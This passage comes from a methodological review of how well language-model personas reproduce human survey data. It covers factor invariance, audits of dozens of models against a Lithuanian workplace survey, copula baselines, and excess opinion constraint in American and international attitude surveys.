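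Someone who uses personas to simulate a survey can answer the objection by claiming only that the synthetic answers have the same distribution as human answers. This does not require a persona to *have* extraversion or an attitude to immigration. The latent factor is then a compact description of which answers go together and how strongly, and equal loadings mean that the same description fits both sets of data. If the loadings are unequal, the simulation has failed by its own standard, whether or not language models have traits. The 2023 paper does not rule this approach out. It accepts that human tests could be informative where language models behave sufficiently like people, provided that researchers establish the likeness case by case and do not infer it from the test scores themselves. It also considers simulated answers promising for finding new questionnaire items.

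The smaller claim supports fewer conclusions because, unlike a theory of personality, a match between two sets of answers does not link those answers to behaviour outside the questionnaire or to questions nobody has asked yet. A study showing that personas reproduce the loadings of twelve questions on immigration provides evidence about those twelve questions, and researchers would need new human data to know whether a thirteenth works the same way.

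## Questionnaire studies using factor analysis and item-level tests

Personas have come closest to passing the four steps of multi-group factor analysis on questionnaires that researchers designed with the help of simulated answers. They did worse on ready-made questionnaires. Cipriani and colleagues tested two questionnaires of each kind, each time comparing about 300 real Britons with about 300 simulated ones. The simulated answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in July 2024. The prompt gave a person's age and sex, as well as their ethnicity in three of the four studies, followed by the whole questionnaire.

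| Questionnaire | CFI at the configural step | Fall at the metric step | Fall at the scalar step | Fall at the strict step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change (ready-made, 15 questions) | 0.894 | 0.041 | 0.091 | 0.762 |
| Confidence in digital skills (ready-made, 25 questions) | 0.953 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.087 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI (new, 9 questions) | 0.980 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.961 |
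| Anxiety about AI (new, 13 questions) | 0.962 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.559 |

The climate questionnaire failed at the configural step, so its later values mean little. The digital-skills questionnaire exceeded the usual limit of 0.01 at the metric step, which suggests some of its questions reflect the underlying confidence more strongly in one source than in the other. The two new questionnaires passed up to the scalar step if a fall of 0.011 is acceptable, as Cipriani and colleagues judged it to be. No questionnaire passed the strict step.

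### Why the new questionnaires did better

For the new questionnaires, Cipriani and colleagues had experts rate a pool of draft questions and collected simulated answers to the ones that survived. They then used an exploratory factor analysis of those answers to choose which questions to keep and how to group them. They did this before collecting any human answers to the questions, so the resulting factors were a real prediction. The three factors for shame and guilt fitted the new human data well (a CFI of 0.963), and the five factors for anxiety fitted adequately (0.943). These results support the researchers' advice to use simulated answers for early drafts of a questionnaire.

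The researchers suggest that a language model reads questions in a standardised way, so factors found in its answers carry over to people. But the selection of questions may be enough to explain why the factors carried over. The analysis kept 13 of the 30 draft questions for the anxiety questionnaire, and questions that group cleanly in simulated answers are probably those whose wording makes the grouping obvious to anyone. The ready-made questionnaires were not filtered this way, so they are the better guide for anyone who wants to simulate an existing survey. For the climate questionnaire, the researchers wonder whether online disinformation had distorted the training text or whether the five-point scale was to blame, but they tested neither idea.

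The personas resembled people in average scores on one questionnaire and in structure on the other. On the climate questionnaire, the personas failed the first test of structure, but their average scores did not differ significantly from people's on any of the four subscales. On the anxiety questionnaire, loadings and intercepts were acceptably equal, but average scores differed significantly on four of the five subscales. With intercepts this close, the differences reflect the attitude itself, so the personas expressed more or less anxiety than the people they were meant to copy.

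The digital-skills study also matched each simulated respondent to a real one of the same age and sex. The questionnaire has six subscales, including communication, safe use and problem solving. All six simulated subscales correlated most with the real problem-solving score, at between 0.29 and 0.35, when each should have correlated most with its own real counterpart. The simulated score for safe use, for example, correlated at 0.29 with real people's confidence in problem solving and at 0.20 with their confidence in safe use. The prompt contained only age and sex, so the simulated subscales were apparently six versions of one score that depended on age and sex. The fit indices do not reveal this weakness, because a six-factor model can fit such data by allowing its factors to be almost perfectly correlated.

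Cipriani and colleagues also compared simulated men with simulated women. On the shame and guilt questionnaire, the CFI stayed at 0.993 or higher through all four steps. When they compared the same simulated answers with those of real people, the CFI at the strict step was zero. Equal measurement among personas therefore does not show equal measurement between personas and people. On the climate questionnaire, the CFI for the gender comparison dropped to 0.640 at the scalar step, so simulated men and women with the same level of awareness answered some questions differently. The researchers split only the simulated sample by gender, so it is unknown whether real men and women differ in the same way.

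### A Lithuanian workplace survey and 37 language models

Evidence from one small model and four questionnaires is limited. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė audited 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026, using a survey that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered in March and April 2020. Its 68 questions form four scales of three subscales each, covering work performance, work engagement, attitudes to organisational change, and engagement with that change. They picked 100 of the employees and gave every model their profiles, which listed gender, age, education, managerial role, length of service, sector and organisation size. Each profile also included the person's own ratings of how intense recent changes at work had been and how much those changes mattered to them personally. All 68 questions went into one prompt, in Lithuanian, so a model could adjust each answer to fit its earlier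 ones.

The audit sums up the result in a similarity score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G.

D compares the marginal distributions of answers in the synthetic and human data. C correlates the 2,278 correlations between pairs of questions in the synthetic data with those in the human data. R compares the two datasets' Cronbach's alpha on the scale for attitudes to change. M compares the indirect effect on which the original survey focused, in which employees who welcome change are more engaged, and engaged employees rate their own performance higher. Among the 263 people, these two links have standardised coefficients of 0.42 and 0.39, which multiply to give an indirect effect of 0.16. M falls from 1 to 0 as the gap between the synthetic and human indirect effects grows from 0 to 0.5. G measures whether differences between groups, such as managers and other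 staff, have the right direction and size.

For comparison, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored artificial answers from a *Gaussian copula*, a statistical method that generates data with given marginal distributions and correlations. It draws 68 correlated numbers from a normal distribution, turns each into a percentile, and looks up the answer at that percentile among real respondents. If 10 per cent of people chose 1 on a question and another 30 per cent chose 2, a draw at the 25th percentile becomes a 2. The method uses no information about what the questions mean. They fitted it on the 163 employees who were not among the 100, and scored the real answers of the 100 in the same way.

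| Source of the answers | Score | D | C | R | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Copula fitted on the other 163 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax M3 (best model) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (second) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (lowest) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

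MiniMax M3, the best of the 37 language models, thus did about as well as a procedure that cannot read text. Its lead over the other models also rests on a near-perfect M, which the real people did not achieve. Because only 100 people were sampled, their indirect effect differed from the full-sample figure by about 0.15. MiniMax M3 came closer to the survey's headline result than the people it was simulating, partly by luck. Most models overstated the indirect effect. The median was 0.42, and five models scored zero on M, with effects between 0.69 and 1.19.

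The comparison favours the copula in one respect, since the copula is fitted to the answers of 163 people who took the same survey, while a language model is given none of them. A researcher with no data cannot fit a copula. The result does show that someone who already has a survey of this size gains little from using a language model to produce more data of the same kind. The ranking also depends on the weights. With more weight on M and G, the best model reached 0.80 and the copula 0.70. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė considered whether models do well because they have memorised the questionnaires, and found that none could reproduce more than 4.7 per cent of the Lithuanian questions nearly word for word.

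They also trained classifiers to tell real respondents from synthetic ones. Given one of each, the classifiers would correctly pick the synthetic one about 99 per cent of the time for the median model and at least 96 per cent of the time for every model. The classifiers could not tell real respondents from those generated by a copula fitted on all 263 people.

### A second sample of people as the benchmark

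A follow-up test in *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) was more favorable to the best models. It included 47 text-generating models and scored every source against only the 100 people whose profiles the models had received. As a human-to-human benchmark, it also scored groups of 100 other employees drawn from the same survey, which averaged 0.79 over 20 draws. The best model reached 0.84, and eight models scored above 0.79.

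Two samples of 100 real people agree poorly on the indirect effect (0.56 on M) and on group differences (0.53 on G), so a model can outscore real people on these components by chance or by giving textbook results. Such scores don't make any of the eight models more human than people. The components with less noise are more informative. On marginal distributions, the second group of people scored 0.99 and no model scored above 0.90. On the pattern of correlations, the best models reached 0.78 and the second group of people 0.73. The best models therefore reproduce which questions correlate more and which less about as well as another human sample of the same size would.

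C does not measure the overall level of the correlations, so a model that doubled every human correlation would still score a perfect 1. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore checked the level separately. The average correlation between two questions was 0.25 among the 100 people and 0.36 for the median model, and 42 of the 47 models were above the human figure. The first principal component, the single weighted sum of answers that captures the most variance, accounted for 33 per cent of the variance among the people and 49 per cent for the median model. The models reproduce which opinions go together, but their answers depend too strongly on one general outlook.

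### Factor congruence and the level expected by chance

To compare latent factors, the audit used *Tucker's congruence coefficient*. For the loadings a₁, a₂, … of the questions on a factor among people, and b₁, b₂, … among personas,

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).

By convention, φ values from 0.85 to 0.94 count as a fair match and values of 0.95 or more as the same factor. The coefficient is lenient. If every persona loading is one and a half times the human loading, φ is still 1. A metric invariance test could detect such a difference if it affected only part of the scale. φ also depends little on which question has which loading. If three questions load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 among people but 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 among personas, φ is 1.45 ÷ 1.49, or 0.97. When a scale has several factors, the software first pairs them to get the best possible match, which raises φ further.

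Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė dealt with this by estimating how high φ would be by chance. They shuffled the question labels on the synthetic loadings 500 times and recalculated φ each time. A model shows evidence of having reproduced the factors only if its real φ exceeds 95 per cent of these values.

| Scale | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
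| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

On work engagement, ten models were no better than chance, including one with a φ of 0.856, which counts as a fair match under the usual rule. The favourable result for work performance is solid, because every model with a valid factor solution easily beat the shuffled values, and the seven models that did not pass had no valid solution. The work performance scale probably makes the task easier, since one of its three subscales covers counterproductive behaviour, which is easy to tell apart from doing one's job well.

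However, a result within the range of chance is weak evidence against a model, because real structure can also fail the test. In the follow-up, the copula fitted on the other 163 employees beat the shuffled values on only three of the four scales, as did the median text-generating model. The size of φ distinguishes the two better, with a median over the four scales of 0.91 for the copula and 0.82 for the median model. The median was 0.97 for the 100 people themselves, but they are part of the sample used as the standard.

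### Subscales that merge

Each scale in the survey is divided into subscales for things its designers considered separate, such as vigour at work and dedication to it. Researchers check whether two subscales are distinct by dividing the average correlation between questions from different subscales by the average correlation between questions from the same subscale. A ratio above 0.85 means that the data do not distinguish the two. Among the Lithuanian employees, 4 of 12 pairs of subscales exceeded that limit, so the questionnaire is far from perfect with people too. Among the 37 models, an average of about two thirds of the pairs exceeded it, and only Qwen 3.5 397B matched the human count.

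The follow-up helps explain the merging. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė subtracted the average correlation between subscales from the average within them and obtained 0.16 for people and 0.17 for the median model, so the absolute gap is intact. But because the language models raise all correlations, the same gap is proportionally smaller, and the ratio crosses the limit. In factor-analytic terms, the language models add a strong general factor on top of the subscales more than they mix up the subscales.

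The audit offers two possible reasons. A model may take a profile to describe one kind of person, such as a diligent one, and answer everything in that direction. Or it may answer 4 to one positive statement and then repeat that score for others that sound similar. Both explanations would depend on the model seeing its earlier answers. The researchers note that they calculated these statistics only for questionnaires sent in a single prompt, so they cannot yet distinguish between the two explanations.

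These analyses do not test measurement invariance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to test it with three factors per scale, but left the test out of their results because the factor models did not converge reliably with 100 synthetic respondents and short subscales. They did not try again in the follow-up, where some synthetic samples had as many as 13 questions that every respondent answered identically. The largest comparison of language models therefore cannot show which part of the factor model produces the excessive correlations. Cipriani and colleagues could address that question, but they used only one language model and few demographic facts, and did not compare human men and women.

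### Changing one attribute of a persona

The same models were surprisingly accurate on differences between groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed a single field in each profile, from manager to ordinary employee or the reverse, and ran the questionnaire again. They measured the change in subscale scores in standard deviations of the human scores.

| Field changed | Average change in synthetic scores | Observed difference between the human groups |
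|---|---|---|
| Managerial role | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.11, not significant |

For role and education, the changes went in the same direction as the human differences in more than 99 per cent of cases. This is evidence against the common worry that models turn every demographic label into a caricature. However, individual models ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 on role, so an accurate average across 37 models does not guarantee that any one of them is accurate. The human figure for education is also uncertain, because only 15 of the 263 employees had no more than secondary education.

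The two columns also measure slightly different things. Changing one field leaves age, sector and everything else unchanged, while real managers differ from other staff in those respects too. The proper comparison would be the human difference between managers and other staff with otherwise similar profiles, which could well be smaller than 0.46. If it is, the models exaggerate the effect of the role itself.

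Even on the favourable reading, the swap results concern only averages. A model can shift managers' average score by the right amount while giving all managers nearly the same answers, and the audit's results for spread and correlation suggest that something like this happens. The median model's standard deviation was 0.55 times the human one on the performance questions and 0.47 times on the engagement questions.

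### What happens on a single question

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent the profiles of 30 employees to each of 31 models 20 times. For the survey statement "I don't like changes", the employees' own answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, had a mean of 2.07 and a standard deviation of 0.83. GPT-5.4 mini came close to that mean, with 1.99, but reproduced almost none of the variation, because it answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts.

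Most models varied their answers between personas, but the differences bore little relation to those between the real people. On average, a persona's answer correlated at only 0.05 with the answer of the person it was based on. It correlated at −0.72 with one field in the profile, the rating of how much recent changes mattered to the person, compared with −0.14 among the 263 real employees. The models answered as if anyone who rated the changes as having little relevance must dislike change. One 48-year-old woman in manufacturing, who had rated the relevance of recent changes at 2 out of 10, gave the statement a 3. Answering as her persona, Gemini 3 Flash gave it a 5 twelve times and a 4 eight times. If one field drives the answers to many questions in this way, those answers will correlate too strongly with each other and produce a stronger general factor than people's answers do.

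The audit also examined which features make a question hard to simulate. The largest errors in marginal distributions occurred on the work engagement scale, the only one with seven answer options, and reverse-worded questions came out somewhat worse than others. Question length made no difference. These results help locate the models' errors, but they do not test for differential item functioning, because the analysis does not match people and personas on the attitude behind each question. A persona sample with less favourable attitudes to change would show errors on every question about change, even if each question worked identically for people and personas. The comparison of students and chatbots by Zeinfeld and colleagues did match on scores, but it concerned knowledge of chemistry and other exam subjects, so it provides little evidence about attitudes.

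Reverse-worded questions help to distinguish a general tendency to agree from other explanations. In the follow-up, the median text-generating model agreed less than people did with positive statements about change and more than people did with negative ones. This pattern fits less favourable attitudes, or answers that depend less on the wording, rather than a tendency to agree with everything. The researchers' index of general agreement also shows only a small shift of 0.21 human standard deviations.

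The first version of the audit mishandled the 13 reverse-worded questions. The human answers to these questions were already reverse-scored in the data file, but the analysis did not reverse-score the models' answers to match. It also left marginal distributions out of the copula's total. As a result, GPT-5.4 mini ranked first among the models with a score of 0.714, slightly ahead of the copula. In the corrected version, it ranks tenth of the 36 models with enough complete answers, and a copula fitted on the whole sample scores well above every model.

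### Prompt format, language and averaging

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that some details of the prompt affect the results considerably. They gave the questionnaire to five models in three ways: as a single prompt, as three prompts, and as twelve prompts with one subscale each. Compared with the single prompt, twelve prompts shifted the subscale scores by between 0.28 and 0.56 standard deviations for four of the models and by 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers conclude that splitting the questionnaire makes personas less consistent. They may be right, but the main fault of these samples is that they are too consistent, and they do not report whether the split versions were closer to the human correlations.

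Translating the questionnaire and the profiles into English changed the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two runs of the same prompt. Rewriting the profile as a paragraph changed the typical model's similarity score by 0.05, and the model rankings before and after the change had a correlation of only 0.51. Small differences between models in such rankings should therefore be given little weight. Adding information about the person did not always raise the average score, which was 0.67 with gender and age alone, 0.61 after adding role and education, and 0.70 with the full profile.

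When the researchers averaged the answers of all 37 models for each persona, the similarity score fell to 0.56, lower than that of any single model. Averaging preserves the errors that the models share and shrinks the differences between personas.

### What the errors do to an analysis

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether inflated correlations would change a study's conclusions. They fitted a regression that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees whose data they had held back. When they fitted the regression on other real employees, it explained 28 per cent of the variance in performance. When they fitted it on synthetic respondents, it did worse than guessing the average for 20 of the 37 models. Four models did as well as the human data, but the model with the highest similarity score was not one of them. According to the follow-up, the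 regression fitted on the GPT-5.4 mini sample failed because it gave attitudes far too much weight. Attitudes and performance correlated at 0.75 in that sample, compared with 0.37 among people.

They also formed seven chains from the subscales, like the one from attitudes through engagement to performance, for which the human data showed no significant indirect effect. The median model produced a significant effect in two of the seven, GPT-5.4 mini in six, and the copula in none. Someone who used synthetic respondents to explore which attitudes influence which would therefore find relationships that a human survey of the same people does not support. The models were much more reliable on the direction of well-known effects, and 36 of the 37 reproduced the direction of the survey's main chain.

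### Newer releases

The follow-up tested 11 models released after the original audit, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the same 100 profiles. In 8 of 10 product lines the newest release scored lower than its predecessor, and in 5 of them the drop was larger than the statistical noise. Claude Opus fell from 0.79 in version 4.7 to 0.74 in 4.8 and 0.61 in 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.51, the lowest of all 47 models.

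The size of some of these falls is misleading. For Claude Opus, most of the drop came from the unstable indirect effect, and without that component version 5.5 was only 0.02 below version 4.8. The direction is more consistent, since the newest release was still lower in 9 of the 10 lines without the component. All models ran with little or no reasoning before the answer, and in the original audit more reasoning helped three of six models and harmed the other three. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė present the comparison as exploratory, but it is enough to show that researchers can't assume a newer model will be a better respondent.

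### Decision models and the limits of a profile

The follow-up also tested 14 *decision models*, a type of language model that became widely available in autumn 2026. For each question, they return a probability for every answer option instead of text. This seems ideal for a survey because it gives a whole distribution rather than one answer. Averaged over the 100 profiles, these probabilities were much closer to the human marginal distributions than answers rounded to one option.

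To build a data file, though, the researcher has to turn each set of probabilities into a single answer. Rounding the expected answer preserves some of the correlations but narrows the distributions. Drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities keeps the distributions wider but weakens the correlations. For Jev 1.13, the best of the decision models, random draws raised D from 0.77 to 0.91 but lowered C from 0.66 to 0.35. Seven of the 14 models lost more than half of their C, because the separate draws add variation that the questions do not share. For GPT-6 Luna, which its maker offers as both a text generator and a decision model, C was 0.57 for generated text and 0.34 for rounded decisions.

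Some decision models also seem to misread negative statements. People gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 1.86 out of 5, while Microsoft-Decision-1 gave it 3.86. The model answered most negative statements as though they were positive. This error would distort the factor structure of any scale that mixes positive and negative statements.

In the follow-up's most instructive comparison, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a regression instead of a language model. They fitted it on the 163 other employees to predict the answer to each question from the profile. When they turned its predictions into synthetic answers by rounding, C reached only 0.23, and when they used random draws, it reached 0.03. With a simple statistical model, real profiles account for very little of the way opinions go together. Most of that pattern comes from personal differences outside the profile.

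To produce human-like correlations, a model therefore has to invent differences of this kind and apply them consistently across questions. The text-generating models, which receive their earlier answers as input, apparently do this, since their median C was 0.73, but they overdo it. Inventing these differences doesn't help them predict individuals. The regression on the profile predicted an employee's answers only 1.0 per cent better than the answer frequencies of the other 163 employees did, and none of the decision models, used without modification, did as well as those frequencies.

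## Comparisons with national and international attitude surveys

The Lithuanian survey consisted of scales, and psychologists write the questions in a scale so that the answers correlate. National attitude surveys are a harder test because one interview may cover abortion, taxes, gun control and trust in the courts, and real people's opinions on such different subjects are often only weakly related. A model that produces overly strong correlations between opinions should make its largest errors on these surveys.

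### How loosely people's opinions hang together

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that the general public's political opinions are only weakly connected, or "constrained". Most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, so a person's view on taxes is a poor predictor of their view on abortion. Only the minority who follow politics closely tend to hold the full set of opinions associated with a party.

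The constraint that exists often has social causes. American conservatives tend to favour strict limits on abortion and few limits on gun sales, though neither view implies the other. People pick up such combinations of views from their families, schools and churches.

Later researchers qualified this account. Achen in 1975, and Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder in 2008, attributed part of the apparent instability of people's opinions to measurement error. Respondents misread questions or choose arbitrarily between neighbouring options, and such errors also weaken correlations. The *reliability* of a question is the correlation between the answers that the same people give to it on two occasions. If two questions are equally reliable,

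observed correlation = reliability × correlation between the underlying opinions.

If each survey question has a reliability of 0.5, two opinions that correlate at 0.4 will correlate at only 0.2 in the survey. People's beliefs may therefore be more strongly connected than their survey answers are. The observed correlation is still the right target for a synthetic sample, because the human survey that the sample replaces would contain the same errors.

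Baldassarri and Gelman's *Partisans without Constraint* (2008) describes Americans who had sorted themselves into parties without becoming ideologically consistent. An accurate simulation of the American public should therefore show weak correlations between unrelated issues and include many Democrats and Republicans who reject part of their party's programme.

### Constraint among personas in the General Social Survey

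Barrie and Cerina compared their 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Because the answers fall into a few ordered categories, Barrie and Cerina estimated *polychoric correlations*, which are correlations between the continuous tendencies assumed to underlie the answers. They filled gaps in the human data by multiple imputation and resampled the respondents to measure uncertainty.

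Two measures summarise each table of correlations. The first is the share of variance that the first principal component captures, which is high when the answers vary mostly along a single dimension, such as left to right. The second is *effective dependence*, which uses the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 if no questions correlate and 0 if some answer follows exactly from the others. For two questions with correlation *r*, it is 1 − *r*².

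The two measures can disagree. Suppose that every pair of questions in one set of six correlates at 0.18, and that another set of six consists of three pairs, with a correlation of 0.90 within each pair and none between pairs. The first principal component captures 32 per cent of the variance in both sets. The determinant is 0.70 in the first set but 0.007 in the second, because the answers in the second set depend more strongly on one another.

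Personas showed substantially more constraint than people. Their constraint also fell much further than people's when Barrie and Cerina removed the part of each answer that the persona's traits predict.

Part of that difference comes from the method. When a model answers each question in a separate call, only the description connects a persona's answers, whereas people with the same profile still differ in ways that affect several opinions at once. The result before the adjustment is more informative, because models given a short list of traits answered more consistently than people with those traits do.

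Barrie and Cerina also took the main dimensions of the human answers as fixed axes and measured how the models' answers varied along them. The models' answers overemphasised the leading dimension and lacked the secondary structure. In a survey, secondary dimensions would capture views that do not line up with the main division, such as those of voters who want both generous welfare and strict policing.

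*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) examines single questions from the same survey and finds that political views predict personas' answers far more strongly than real people's. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but between 60 and 69 per cent among personas. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation among Americans and up to 67 per cent in one model.

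### Unrelated issues and the party line

Bang, Kim and Min measured the same distortion more closely in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They used three American surveys. In the first, 622 online workers in the control group of an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces answered 14 questions on subjects from climate policy to veterans' health care. In the second, 856 respondents answered 12 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas. The prompts gave each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

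The table shows each statistic as a multiple of the human value, so 1 is an exact match. "Unrelated issues" are questions from different subject areas, and the table gives their average absolute correlation. The last row compares humans with other humans as a benchmark.

| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Gap between the parties | Spread within a party | Variance explained by party |
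|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, opinion-piece study | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending study | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B, opinion-piece study | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B, spending study | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
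| GPT-6.1-Sol, opinion-piece study | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
| Two human samples | 0.98–1.08 | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 |

Every model falls outside the human range on every statistic. Bang, Kim and Min, using Converse's terms, say the personas answer like a population of ideologues. In this small sample, greater model size did not bring the results within the human range, though GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions together, while the researchers read the other two models' answer probabilities question by question.

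Wrong averages do not explain the excess correlation between issues. Bang, Kim and Min adjusted the synthetic answers so that every question had exactly the same marginal distribution as in a separate human sample. In the opinion-piece study, the correlation between unrelated issues was still 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma. Making the adjustment separately among Democrats, independents and Republicans removed the excess gap between the parties, but the table of correlations remained well outside the human range. Such an adjustment shifts and stretches the answers to one question at a time, so it cannot add correlations that were missing from the personas' answers.

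Research on measurement error suggests a more serious alternative explanation, that personas might answer with less random error than people do, which would bring their correlations closer to the true ones. This does not fit Qwen. After the adjustment to the overall distributions, the reliability of its personas was only 0.62 times the human level, so their answers contained more random variation than people's. Dividing the excess of 1.54 by 0.62 suggests that the opinions behind Qwen's answers correlate roughly 2.5 times as strongly as people's. The same calculation for Gemma, whose reliability was 1.09 times the human level, gives about 2.2. The two models therefore distort opinion to a similar degree, but random variation in Qwen's answers hides part of its distortion.

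Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, tested nine models against twenty sources of human data. They found that the models often answered too consistently when asked the same question again, and altered the relationships between traits. A study that reports correlations without reliability can therefore make a noisy model look more faithful than a consistent one.

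Bang, Kim and Min also ran a simple program to test how much of the human pattern party can explain. It drew each respondent's answers at random from the answer frequencies in that person's party. Its output had the right gap between parties and the right spread within them, but no connection between opinions among members of the same party. The correlation between unrelated issues was 0.49 of the human level in the opinion-piece study, 0.66 in the General Social Survey and 0.45 in the spending study. These figures are too high because the average ignores the sign of each correlation, so chance correlations in small samples raise it. A version that ignored party still scored 0.37, 0.40 and 0.16. So among people, party accounts for only part of the connection between issues, and the rest comes from differences among members of the same party. The remedy Bang, Kim and Min propose therefore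 gives each persona lasting disagreements with its own side.

All three surveys are American, and every prompt stated the person's party and ideology. Few countries have politics so thoroughly organised around a single division, and few prompts give the model such a strong cue. Surveys from other countries show whether the excess is general to language models or results from these conditions.

### Ten group averages from the World Values Survey

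Williams and colleagues tested structure on a much wider range of questions, 193 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They compared two ways of making one small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer as a member of a group. The first was a persona prompt. The second was OpinionGPT, a version of the model trained further on Reddit forums where members of a group answer questions, such as AskAGerman.

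OpinionGPT's training produced marginal distributions closer to the human ones than the unprompted model's for all ten groups, and closer than those from persona prompting for eight. Persona prompting made answers less varied than the unprompted model's, often reducing them to a single stereotypical option, but OpinionGPT often overstated disagreement within a group.

Williams and colleagues could not include 18 questions in the correlations because their answer options have no order. The other 175 questions form 15,225 pairs. They calculated a correlation for each pair in both the human and the synthetic data, and measured how well the two lists of correlations agreed.

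| Source | Agreement with the human pattern, single questions | Typical error, single questions | Agreement with the human pattern, 12 topics | Typical error, 12 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Human averages in shuffled order | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

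Agreement is measured as a correlation, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The typical error is the root mean square difference between the human and synthetic correlations. Persona prompting is slightly better at identifying which questions are correlated, and OpinionGPT is slightly closer to the human data on the size of the correlations for single questions. The two halves of the human sample agree almost perfectly, so sampling error in the survey cannot explain either method's disagreement with the human data.

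The errors are large: the two methods improve only modestly on guessing a correlation of zero for every pair. Shuffling ten averages independently for each question produces random correlations with a variance of exactly 1/9. Given the error of 0.849 in the third row, the human correlations must have a typical size of about 0.78, which is also the typical error from guessing zero.

A typical correlation of 0.78 would be very surprising among individuals. It is this high here because each correlation is calculated from the average answers of ten groups, as Robinson's work on census divisions would suggest. Men and women worldwide, or older and younger adults, have similar averages on most questions, so the correlations probably depend mostly on differences among Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people in the Middle East, and between liberals and conservatives.

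The test thus covers only between-group structure, so its result is compatible with any pattern of opinion among individual Germans or conservatives. Phi-3 Mini is also far smaller than the models that researchers now use for simulation, so its low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Country names in the European Social Survey

Most international benchmarks do not test the structure of attitudes, meaning how answers to different questions are related. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines twenty datasets covering participants from more than 130 countries; the datasets include the European Social Survey, Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro. A model earns 100 points if its predicted distribution of answers matches the human one and 0 if it does no better than predicting equal shares for all options. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.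 The benchmark scores each question separately, so a model could score 100 and still get the relationships between answers entirely wrong.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) separates differences between countries from differences within them. It covers 42 questions and 30 countries from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, with 685 respondents per country. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, received up to 20 facts about each person and one question at a time. For every question, Wang correlated the synthetic country averages with the real ones.

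A profile with only gender, age and birth year produced a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52, and the name alone did just as well. Further details brought no consistent gain, and some lowered the score. When Wang gave every persona the name of a wrong country, recovery of the respondents' real country fell to 0.34 on questions whose numbers run in the same direction as the wording, compared with 0.40 for the same profile with no country name. The models' answers evidently reflected a general assumption about the named country.

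These assumptions may reflect survey results in the training data or national stereotypes, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. They are not very accurate. Averaging a country's neighbours gave a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.44 for Qwen with full profiles, and came closer to the actual level of opinion on 41 of the 42 questions.

Within countries, the models recovered almost none of the differences between respondents. The median correlation between a persona's answer and that of the matching respondent was at most 0.028. A regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, so the profiles contained usable information. In a repeated run, 95 per cent of the variation within countries was random variation between runs.

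If only 5 per cent of the variance in each answer is stable, and each question goes to the model separately, two questions can correlate at no more than about 0.05 within a country. These personas' opinions are therefore barely related to one another, whereas those in the American studies were too closely related. Country averages also varied too little, with between 22 and 28 per cent of the human spread. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, by contrast, reports that two Claude models and a larger Llama let country determine answers too strongly on nearly all of 32 combinations of question and country in the World Values Survey. Suchecki and Florès likewise found that the persona predicted too much of the answer when they gave two larger commercial models a profile with 21 personal values. A small model that draws its answers largely at random can thus show too little constraint, so excess constraint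 is not universal among language models.

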